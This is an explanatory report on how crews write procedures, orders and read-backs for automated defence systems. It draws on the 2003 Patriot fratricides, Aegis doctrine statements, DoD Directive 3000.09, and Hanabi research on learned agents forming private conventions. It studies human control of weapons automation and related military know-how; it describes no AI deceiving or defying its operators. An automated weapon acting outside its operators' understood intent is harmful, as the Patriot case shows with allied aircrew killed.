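# Standard procedures and common training for crews working with automated defence systems

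## How shared procedures let crews anticipate one another

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written, rehearsed way of doing a recurring task that everyone in a unit follows. Armed forces depend on SOPs because people change posts, fall ill or die, and their replacements must work immediately with colleagues they may never have met. Automated defence systems now do some of the work of these units. An air-defence battery can track and classify aircraft, a ship's combat system can assign weapons to incoming missiles, and an uncrewed aircraft can fly as wingman to a crewed one. These systems have to fit into procedures written for human crews, and that fit is harder to maintain when a system has learned its behaviour from data or when engineers update it often.

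A tank crew's fire command is an example of such a procedure. In a tank with a crew of four, such as the American Abrams, a commander who spots an enemy tank says "gunner, sabot, tank". The first word alerts the gunner, the second names the ammunition (sabot is an armour-piercing dart) and the third describes the target. The gunner answers "identified" after finding the target in the sight. The loader answers "up", meaning the gun is loaded, the safety is off and the loader is clear of the recoil. The commander says "fire" only after both replies, and the gunner then says "on the way" and pulls the trigger. The driver says nothing but hears the exchange and holds the tank steady.

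A loader from another battalion can climb in and do this on the first day, because both battalions use the same words in the same order. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged that when a quiet spell turns into heavy work, a tank crew's success depends largely on how its members communicate and how stress affects that communication. Stress disrupts communication less when crews use short, fixed phrases.

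### Doctrine, procedures and interoperability

SOPs are the most specific layer of what a force has agreed about how it fights. Doctrine sets out the principles, from which staffs derive procedures. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the detailed methods units use to apply doctrine with particular equipment. In air defence, doctrine might require a single commander to control all fires over a defended area. The TTPs would then describe how a battery with a given radar and missile works under that commander, and the battery's SOP would specify who speaks, to whom and in what words when an unknown aircraft crosses a certain line.

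Interoperability is the ability of different units, services or countries to operate together. Its technical part is having equipment that works together, with radios that connect and data formats that match. Its procedural part is agreement on steps and on the meaning of words. Its human part covers language, training, habits and trust in one another. Units can succeed in one part and fail in another. Two batteries may exchange radar tracks perfectly and still fail to coordinate if one crew thinks an order to stop firing covers missiles already in flight and the other does not.

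### Joint activity

Research on coordination can help explain why a few agreed words are so useful to a crew. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends the linguist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. It calls an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms don't meet this definition, because neither is responding to the other.

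Joint activity has three requirements. Interpredictability means that each member can predict what the others will do well enough to plan around it, including how long a task will take them and how hard they will find it. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that members share and know they share. It lets a relay runner say only "stick" and have the next runner reach back for the baton. Directability means that one partner can deliberately change what another is doing when conditions or priorities change.

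These depend on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to keep coordinating. Each party gives up some convenience for the joint work, corrects misunderstandings when they notice them, and gives notice before dropping out. Klein and colleagues give the example of a two-car convoy in which Bob follows Alice home from a party. Alice has to drive more slowly than she otherwise would and avoid complicated short cuts. If the convoy was arranged only through an intermediary, Bob may see her turning down side streets, conclude that she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him.

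People also lose common ground as they work together. In the typical failure described by Klein and colleagues, one person wrongly believes that another knows something. The second person does not know that he should know it, so he never asks, and the first takes his silence as confirmation. In one flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a leaking fuel tank. The captain suspected a faulty gauge, but he reasoned that a real leak would lighten one wing and make the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was keeping it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

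### What an SOP supplies

Klein and colleagues list the kinds of mutual knowledge that matter most in a team: each member's role, the routines the team can carry out, and each member's skills, goals and "stance", which includes fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities. An SOP defines almost all of the roles and routines, and it gives signals fixed meanings. It can also partly provide directability by stating who may order a halt and in what words. Goals come mostly from the day's orders. Crew members have to learn each other's skills and stance by watching one another.

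A shared procedure also makes inaction informative. If a loader must say "up" when the gun is ready, the crew can infer a problem when the call does not come. This works only if the procedure fixes when the action is due. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, describes what happens when the timing is not fixed. Airlines' procedures and training already covered the duty of the pilot who is not flying to monitor the other and challenge mistakes, yet pilots failed to do so in 31 of the 37 accidents the Board had reviewed. Crews left 28 poor tactical decisions unchallenged, 20 of which were failures to act, such as a captain not breaking off an unstable approach. A first officer may have seconds or minutes to speak up but no cue for when to do so, and may also fear that a challenge will look like an attack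 on the captain's authority.

Klein and colleagues conclude that no amount of procedure can wholly prevent breakdowns. They distinguish conventions, which are rules from outside the episode, such as SOPs, from precedents, which are understandings that a particular team builds up as it works. This distinction suggests that strangers should be weakest where a team relies on precedents, because a newcomer arrives knowing only the conventions.

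### Testing the claim on crews of strangers

Airlines offer the best test because most of them pair pilots only briefly. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) was prudent to say only that flight training had standardised procedures well enough for crew members to "theoretically work together". The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The captain and first officer were on their first day together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which this information was known (73 percent), and on their first flight together in 7 of 16 (44 percent).

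These shares mean little without the corresponding figures for uneventful flights. The Board asked four airlines how long their crew pairings lasted on average in one month of 1993. It then divided one by that length to estimate the chance that any given flight or day was a crew's first together.

| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accident crews, 1978–1990 | 44% | 73% |
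| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | not available |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | not available |

Even at the small passenger airline's rate, chance would put four or five first-day crews among the 15 accidents, and the Board found 11. The comparison is still rough. The 1993 figures date from after the period of the accidents and cover only four airlines, two of which could not give a figure for days. The accident records have a larger gap, as they lack the first-day information for 22 of the 37 cases. If investigators noted a crew's history mainly when the pilots were strangers, the 73 percent is too high. If none of those 22 crews was on its first day, the most sceptical assumption, the share falls to 30 percent, which is level with the small passenger airline's rate and still over four times the major airline's. The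 review also covered only accidents in which the crew's actions played a part, so it cannot show whether new pairs were as common in accidents with other causes.

The Board cited as support a NASA simulator experiment, which it described as a comparison of crews who had recently flown together with crews who had not. The familiar crews performed better and made fewer serious errors. *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986) reports the experiment, which was designed to study fatigue. Twenty volunteer crews flew a realistic simulated trip that included a mechanical fault. Half came to the simulator within two or three hours of finishing three days of intensive short-haul flying, and half after at least three days off. The tired crews did better and talked to each other more. Familiarity is a plausible reason, since the tired crews had usually just flown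 together. But the experimenters assigned crews only by duty or rest, so recent practice at the controls could account for some of the difference.

Other results conflict with these. *Crew Familiarity*, an analysis of 154 normal airline flights, 31 percent of them with unfamiliar crews, found that unfamiliar crews made more errors, and errors of different types, but managed them no worse. It concludes that having recently flown together has little operational significance for managing errors. In the only military comparison among these studies, *Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996), 17 US Air Force tanker crews flew the same simulated mission with an in-flight emergency. The nine crews that always flew together made more minor errors than the eight newly formed ones (4.4 per mission against 2.6), with no difference in major errors. Barker and colleagues suggest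 that people who know each other too well may grow careless, but 17 crews is a small sample.

So acquaintance seems to help in some conditions, but trained crews can still catch their mistakes without it. This is fairly good evidence for standard procedures, but it is indirect because every crew in these studies already had them. The studies therefore measure what acquaintance adds to standard procedures. None compared strangers who shared a procedure with strangers who did not, and none observed crews in combat.

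### Who acts and who can intervene

An automated system takes over some steps of the exchange within a crew, and the crew's task depends on which ones. The operating mode sets which steps the system takes by itself and which wait for a person. For example, when a battery faces an incoming missile under manual control, a person uses the machine to carry out each step, from picking the target to firing. With a person in the loop, the machine may find the target and prepare the shot, but it then stops until someone approves. Under supervisory control, the machine also fires by itself, while a person monitors it and can intervene. Under autonomous control, it completes the engagement with no one in a position to intervene.

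These labels describe particular functions more than whole machines. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* asks both whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action and perhaps very little for any other. Likewise, the same battery could fire on ballistic missiles under supervision but wait for approval before firing on aircraft.

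A crew needs to predict the machine's behaviour more as it takes less part in the action. An operator who must approve every shot can still refuse a proposal that comes as a surprise. A supervisor has only the time between recognising a mistake and its consequences, and must know in advance what the machine is about to do in order to use that time. Formal power to intervene therefore does not reliably show that a crew has actual control. The National Academies report that a NATO working group concluded that meaningful human control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict both the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment.

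### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. Operators who trust it too little waste its help by rechecking correct results while a missile approaches, and those who trust it too much can let a wrong classification lead to a launch. The second danger became clear in 2003, when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft. Simply raising operators' trust would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

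How far an operator should trust an alarm usually depends on what share of the aircraft are hostile, even if the machine never changes. Suppose that a classifier flags 99 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 2 percent of friendly ones. If 100 of 10,000 aircraft are hostile, it will flag 99 hostile and 198 friendly aircraft, so two alarms in three will be false. If half of the 10,000 are hostile, it will flag 4,950 hostile and 100 friendly aircraft, and 98 percent of the alarms will be right. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to any classifier. An operator who learned to trust the alarm during a heavy raid would be badly mistaken to trust it as much on a quiet day with airliners overhead.

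People decide how much to rely on one another partly by noticing signs of strain. A tired colleague slows down, speaks less clearly and misses small things before large ones. Machines often show no such signs. According to the National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, automated systems have tended to fail suddenly when overloaded, while people's performance declines gradually and they remain partly effective. A long run of correct results may therefore be a poor guide to how a machine will perform outside the conditions it can handle.

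### What a machine must offer

Some researchers doubt that "teammate" is the right word for a machine. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users about what a machine can do, and prefers terms such as "supertool" that make clear people are in charge. A National Academies committee discussed his objection and replied that soldiers have long worked with animals, and that calling a machine a team member does not give it equal authority. The choice of word makes little difference to someone writing a procedure. A machine does not have to accept the Basic Compact as a person does, but somebody must carry out the duties the Compact sets. Where the machine cannot notice and repair a misunderstanding, the SOP has to give that job to a named member of the crew.

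The machine must also behave consistently enough in a given mode that an operator who trained on another set can predict what it will do. It must make its current target, state and next action obvious to the crew early enough for them to respond. They must be able to redirect it in the time available, and when they order it to stop, it should show that it is stopping, not just that it received the order. It must also signal trouble before it fails. The National Academies call for a warning as automation nears the limit of its authority or capability, but concede that this is hard to design because the machine must detect a problem while it still appears to be working normally.

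An automated system's signals must also keep their meaning. A tank loader's call of "up" is useful because it stands for the same checks in every tank. A battery's "ready" can be useful in the same way if it stands for conditions the crew has learned. If an update changes those conditions but not the word on the screen, the crew gets a false signal, and a newcomer who knows the procedure perfectly will act on it.

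## Writing the machine's operating modes into the crew's orders

A unit that receives an automated system first has to describe each operating mode in terms its crew can use. The description needs to cover what the machine does unprompted, what it waits for, who may change the mode, and which spoken order produces which machine action. Human crews can leave some of this unwritten because a tank loader who hears an odd order can ask what the commander meant, whereas a machine responds to its settings and inputs regardless of what anyone intended.

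The first two entries cover what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator hesitates, the system holds fire when a person is in the loop but fires under supervisory control. The entry on who may change the mode matters because the person who gives an order and the person who sets the mode may be kilometres apart. If a battery can change modes without telling its headquarters, an order from headquarters can have an effect that nobody there expects. Spoken orders need their own entry because someone has to hear a phrase and turn a switch in response. The phrase may be older than the switch and may have been harmless on earlier equipment.

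### Two designs for automatic fire

The US Navy's Aegis combat system, which connects a warship's radars to its weapons, leaves much of the first entry for the ship to fill in. The command team enters conditional "doctrine statements", each of which pairs a description of a track (the system's record of one detected object) with an action for the system to take when a track fits. In an invented example, the system would automatically engage any track that lacks a friendly identification, flies below 100 metres, moves faster than 250 metres per second and is closing on the ship from within 20 kilometres. A missile skimming the sea would fit this description, but an airliner at 10,000 metres would be left for the crew to decide about. In crowded waters the command team could shorten the range or switch the statement off.

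This flexibility makes the ship harder for a newcomer to predict. Two ships with identical software can treat the same track differently because their command teams have activated different statements. Ten statements that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, far more than a crew could rehearse. Ideally, a ship's SOP would group the statements into a few named sets, specify who may activate each set, and make the list of active statements part of every change of watch. The command team also has to get the conditions right in advance, because if it forgets one, the system will fire on tracks that nobody intended as targets.

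The US Army's Patriot air-defence system gives its crew a much coarser choice. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Semi-automatic mode keeps a person in the loop. In automatic mode, a form of supervisory control, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

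Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points", his term for places where operators could influence the engagement logic while it was running. A Patriot crew therefore has less to memorise than an Aegis crew, since a newcomer can learn most of what the battery will do from the name of the mode. But a commander who wants something between the two modes has to improvise it with other controls, as commanders did in 2003.

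### How automatic mode came into use

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down ballistic missiles in a nuclear attack. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. That was reasonable at the edge of space, where few friendly objects fly and the alternative to firing was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a system is much more likely to misidentify objects.

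Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Early studies suggested that the algorithms were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army kept the automatic mode for possible Cold War emergencies but initially instructed units in writing not to use it, which matched the system's known limits.

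From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. These engagements were too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions several reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, though he calls them anecdotal. After the war the Army was confident in the system and kept relying on automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning of the risks, but he says system and training developers ignored his advice to be cautious. In his view, the Army had switched to automatic mode and assumed that nothing else about the crew's job needed to change.

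### The two shootdowns

By Hawley's count, Patriot batteries engaged targets 11 times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and twice destroyed allied aircraft. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. The rules of engagement allowed units to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and a battery shot down the Tornado, killing both men on board.

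Commanders then told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, tracking and classifying objects, but it could not fire until at least one launcher returned to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before any missile launched, and the measure gave them one. But bringing a launcher to ready, which had been a preparation for firing, was now the last human step before a launch when the system was in automatic mode and a hostile track was on the screen.

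The second shootdown happened under this new arrangement. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer directing several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries prepared to engage, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system fired from the first available launcher. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or did not remember, under pressure, what the order would do.

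The missile was designed to destroy its target by hitting it, using its own seeker for the final approach. When the seeker switched on, there was no ballistic missile to find, but a US Navy F-18 was nearby. The missile struck the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

### The order as a table

The battery's engagement mode and the state of its launchers were the two settings that determined what it would do. The table follows Hawley's description and applies when the system is holding a track it has classified as a hostile ballistic missile.

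| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No launch. The system lacks both an operator's authorisation and a ready launcher. | Launch only after an operator authorises it. |
| **Automatic mode** | No launch. The system lacks only a ready launcher. | Launch from the first available launcher unless an operator halts it. |

The order moved the batteries from automatic mode with launchers on standby to automatic mode with launchers ready. The director seems to have had in mind the cell above, semi-automatic mode with launchers ready, where the battery is prepared and the system waits. His order would have meant "prepare" to both the crews and the system in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it meant "fire", and its wording didn't show which mode applied.

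The phrase was also harmless in automatic mode when the system held no hostile track, so a battalion could have used it on many quiet days without discovering what it would do during an alert. Procedure writers therefore have to test each order against the worst situation in which someone might give it.

The table shows a second problem. With the system in automatic mode and the launchers on standby, the only remaining step was the launch, so any order that changed the launcher setting was an order to fire. The director needed a phrase that told people to check the track without changing the machine's settings. The invented orders below show how an SOP could distinguish the three things he might have wanted.

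| Order | What the machine does | Read-back before anyone touches a switch |
|---|---|---|
| "Check track. Launchers stay on standby." | Nothing new | "Mode automatic. Launchers staying on standby." |
| "Go to semi-automatic, then launchers to ready." | Waits for an operator's authorisation | "Semi-automatic first, then ready. No launch without your order." |
| "Engage. Launchers to ready." | Fires at the hostile track | "Mode automatic, hostile track held. Ready will fire. Confirm engage." |

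The sequence in the second order matters because a crew that brought the launchers to ready before changing the mode would pass through the cell in which the system fires. The order also has a drawback, because semi-automatic mode gives too little automated support for engaging a ballistic missile. If the track had been real, switching modes might have let the missile through. For this threat it would have been better to keep the launchers on standby during the check and say "engage" only if the check confirmed the track.

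A read-back, in which the receiver repeats an order before acting on it, would have helped only if it contained more than the order. If a battery had answered only "launchers to ready", both sides would have agreed on the words and still misunderstood each other. The read-back has to include the current mode and what will happen next, and the operator should read the mode from the screen, not recall it from memory, which may be wrong. Adding "Ready will fire" would have given the director a chance to say that he did not want to fire.

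Both remedies take seconds, and a crew facing a ballistic missile has few to spare. They would also have dealt with only one of the two errors. If the director had believed the false track and decided to engage it, a perfectly worded order would have had the same result. The argument for them is based on one accident, and exercises with crews under realistic time pressure would provide better evidence.

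### What followed, and who was to blame

Patriot units worked under the operational control of the US Air Force. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the controlling authority. Of the four entries, this changed what the battery had to wait for. It made another mistaken launch much less likely. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission first, and Hawley judges that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

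The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking, and Hawley told the officer who led the inquiry that research on human performance supported its conclusions.

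Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory for a separate assessment. He wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The laboratory looked mainly at the organisation and found that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic system is different work from operating a manual one.

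Britain held its own inquiry into the loss of the Tornado and published a summary in 2004. The board found that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, that the battery lacked its full communications equipment, and that the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. It also found fault with the Patriot crew's training and the rules for firing.

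The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the 2003 campaign and reported in January 2005. Its task force identified three main weaknesses: identification equipment that worked very poorly, too little information sharing between allied air-defence systems, and a way of operating that was too automatic for the conditions. Patriot's designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 it faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With hostile missiles that rare, most alarms could be false. The task force called for more operator involvement and control.

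These findings are mostly compatible, since each inquiry examined a different part of the chain. They disagree most over how much to expect of the last person in the chain. The Army board expected the tactical director to notice and correct the error during the missile's flight. The Defense Science Board wanted a system that gave operators more control earlier, which would also reduce the need for such corrections. Hawley's account of the misunderstood order supports the second approach. However, he is not a neutral witness, since he had predicted trouble in 1992 and worked on the laboratory's assessment, and he published his recollections 14 years after the event.

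After the shootdowns, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight of its engagement decisions. Hawley thought the Army's changes to training fell short, and he reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such systems is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each system must have training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) that, together with testing, give enough confidence that it will work as expected. The system must also keep each engagement within the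 time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input.

The directive has three rules for the operator's interface:

- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it clearly indicates which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
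- It must provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

An interface that met the first rule in 2003 would have shown that the system was going to launch as soon as a launcher came to ready. It would also have had to show this to the tactical director, who was at the battalion's command post, while the relevant mode was that of the batteries. Anyone judging an interface against the directive should therefore check the screen of each person whose orders can cause a launch, as well as the screen beside the launch controls.

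Several authorities share responsibility for the procedures.

| Authority | Duty under the directive |
|---|---|
| Military services | Develop doctrine, TTPs and training; certify that operators have completed training; periodically review all three so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and can't do |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Develop joint doctrine, TTPs and training |
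| Combatant commanders, who run operations | Use each system in a way consistent with its design, testing, operator training, doctrine and TTPs |
| Senior reviewers, before fielding | Verify that interfaces, doctrine, TTPs and training have been shown to support human judgement |

The standby measure of 2003 was a safeguard that commanders added during a war, and it gave an existing order a new effect. Under the present directive, a combatant commander who wanted to do the same would have to ask whether the change was consistent with what the crews had learned. If it was not, the crews would need a new entry in their procedures before the change took effect.

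The review before fielding is the directive's most demanding check on procedures, because the reviewers must see them demonstrated. The directive exempts systems from this review if they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, an operator supervises them, and their targets are equipment and not people. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit this description when they defend against incoming missiles. The rules on interfaces, training and TTPs still apply to exempt systems, but the senior officials do not have to verify compliance. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as an uncrewed wingman that carries only sensors.

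The directive also contains no rule on the wording of orders. However, its provisions on retesting a changed system refer to a "state transition matrix", a table of the operating states a system can be in and its ability to move between them. Where engineers have made such a matrix, a unit's staff could add columns for the spoken order that causes each transition, the person who may give it, and the read-back. It would then be easy to spot a phrase that appeared beside both a harmless transition and a launch.

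Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In a NOTUS news report, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires appropriate human judgement, which is looser. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system also covers systems that select and engage targets without further input but that an operator can override, such as Patriot in automatic mode. A crew that took the official's description literally would expect the system to wait for approval when it was in fact about to fire.

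Hawley had a similar worry about the older requirement for "positive human control" in air defence. He writes that nobody clearly defined it and that officials considered it satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. A written table of modes and orders is a firmer standard because an inspector can pick a cell, ask an operator what the system will do next, and compare the answer with the table.

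KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The survey was conducted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials from four projects reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Those principles come from a 2021 memo that is less binding than a directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09. It is still a reason to ask for the procedures and training records when a project claims to follow the policy.

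### Whether the directive changed in 2026

The January 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the policy in March. On 5 June President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports the order and also dates the last update to January 2023. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised text by early December 2026, although it may have completed one.

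The memorandum describes the revision only in general terms. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, as part of a wider policy of adopting AI faster. It does not mention operator interfaces or TTPs, so it is unclear whether the rules on them will change.

Proposals from outside the Pentagon focus on definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon should tighten its existing categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a separate weapon system with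 its own doctrine, tactics and training. If the Pentagon accepted that, units would need to define modes and write orders for targeting software as well as for the launchers it directs.

Until a new text appears, staffs work from the 2023 directive. Because a review is due every year, an SOP should record which version it is based on, so that the next staff can tell whether a policy change affects the crew's orders.

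## Deciding between fixed rules and learned behaviour

A staff can fill in a table of modes and orders only if it can find out what the machine will do in each case. If the system follows written rules, the staff can read them. A learned policy is behaviour a system acquired by training on data or simulation, so there may be no written rules to read. This makes the policy hard to describe in a procedure even if it never changes after delivery, and harder still if the system keeps learning in service.

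In reinforcement learning, a common way to train systems that act, a program attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. The score does not depend on whether a person would recognise the behaviour. If two behaviours score equally well, training may produce either one, and the crew may be unfamiliar with both.

### How private conventions arise

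Suppose one partner, the sender, can see which of k actions the situation requires, and the other has to carry it out. The sender has k signals with no assigned meanings. The two train together until each signal stands for a different action, and from then on they succeed every time. With three signals, six possible codes work perfectly, so chance events early in training decide which one the pair adopts.

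When the sender from one pair works with the receiver from another, the receiver is equally likely to have learned any of the k actions for a given signal, so their two codes match on 1/k of the signals on average. With ten signals, the new partners succeed a tenth of the time, no better than if the receiver guessed at random. More practice within the original pairs would not help, because both pairs already have perfect scores.

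In this example, someone could test the sender, write its code down in ten lines and teach it to the receiver. This is much harder when a signal's meaning depends on the circumstances, as it does in most real tasks.

### Separately trained partners in Hanabi

Researchers have studied the problem extensively in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players build a pile for each colour in ascending order and score a point for each card they add, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. There are too few hints to identify every card, so good players also work out why their partner chose a particular hint.

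*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) tested the ten best two-player agents from 50 independent runs of one learning method. Each agent scored 20 or more when paired with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when the agents were paired with each other, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a team that made three wrong plays lost all its points, but the agents' habits did conflict. One agent used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used different colours to show which card to play.

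Private conventions did not appear with every training method. Agents trained with another method, called Rainbow, settled on nearly the same strategy in each run, mostly using number hints to mark the newest card as playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this was partly because the agents could remember only the last action, which left fewer strategies available. When playing with their own copies, the Rainbow agents averaged 20.64, against 22.73 for the other method, though they had trained on far fewer games.

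Written rules did not guarantee cooperation either. SmartBot, a hand-written program, works out what each player knows by assuming that its partner follows the same rules. When Bard and colleagues paired it with their learned agents, it crashed because the agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the teams then scored zero. However, a person reading SmartBot's rules could have spotted the assumption beforehand.

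### Training methods that discourage private conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain one remedy with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two players who train together will settle on one of the nine, but if either is then matched with a stranger trained the same way, they can expect only about 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is worth less in training, but it is the only one that differs from the rest, so strangers can both choose it and score 0.9 every time.

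Other-Play, the training method Hu and colleagues propose, favours choices of this kind by scrambling interchangeable labels, which in Hanabi are the colours. During training, the method randomly renames the colours separately for each partner, so a code such as "blue means play your first card" stops working. The table shows average scores for 12 agents trained with each method.

| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained partners |
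|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The two agents score almost the same with a training partner, so a buyer who saw only those scores could not tell which one fails with unfamiliar partners.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points from games they lost. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on one Hanabi website, and a best earlier result of 15 for a rule-based agent playing with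 people.

Other-Play does not remove every private convention. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colours are renamed. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that the problem can arise even in a game with two levers and two rounds. After matching in the first round, the partners can both repeat their choice or both switch. Both plans are optimal under Other-Play, but a partner who repeats will not match one who switches.

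Other researchers vary the training partners. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) trains eight agents by self-play and then trains new ones to cooperate with all of them. Variety alone may not be enough, since Hu and colleagues had tried training a population of agents without success. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (2020), Canaan, Gao and colleagues trained agents with rule-based partners. Most of the agents played well only with partners they had met in training, although training with one particular partner produced a much more general policy. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models* replaces the partner with a model of human decisions, because people cannot play the millions of games that training requires.

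Most of this research prevents partners from agreeing on anything beforehand. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which tests agents built on language models, renumbers the levers separately for each player so that they can't coordinate by both choosing lever 1. A military developer has an easier problem because an SOP supplies the kind of shared label that these experiments remove. The force can fix the meaning of the signals first, then require the developer to train the system with partners that use them. The system could still develop private habits wherever the SOP leaves a choice open.

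### How people rated learned partners

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, report an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, funded by the US Department of Defense. Twenty-nine adults played three games with the rule-based SmartBot and three with a learned Other-Play agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers had expected the learned agent to score higher and be preferred. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a sample this small could miss a modest difference. Players favoured SmartBot on seven of eight comparison questions, including those on trust, understanding and reliability.

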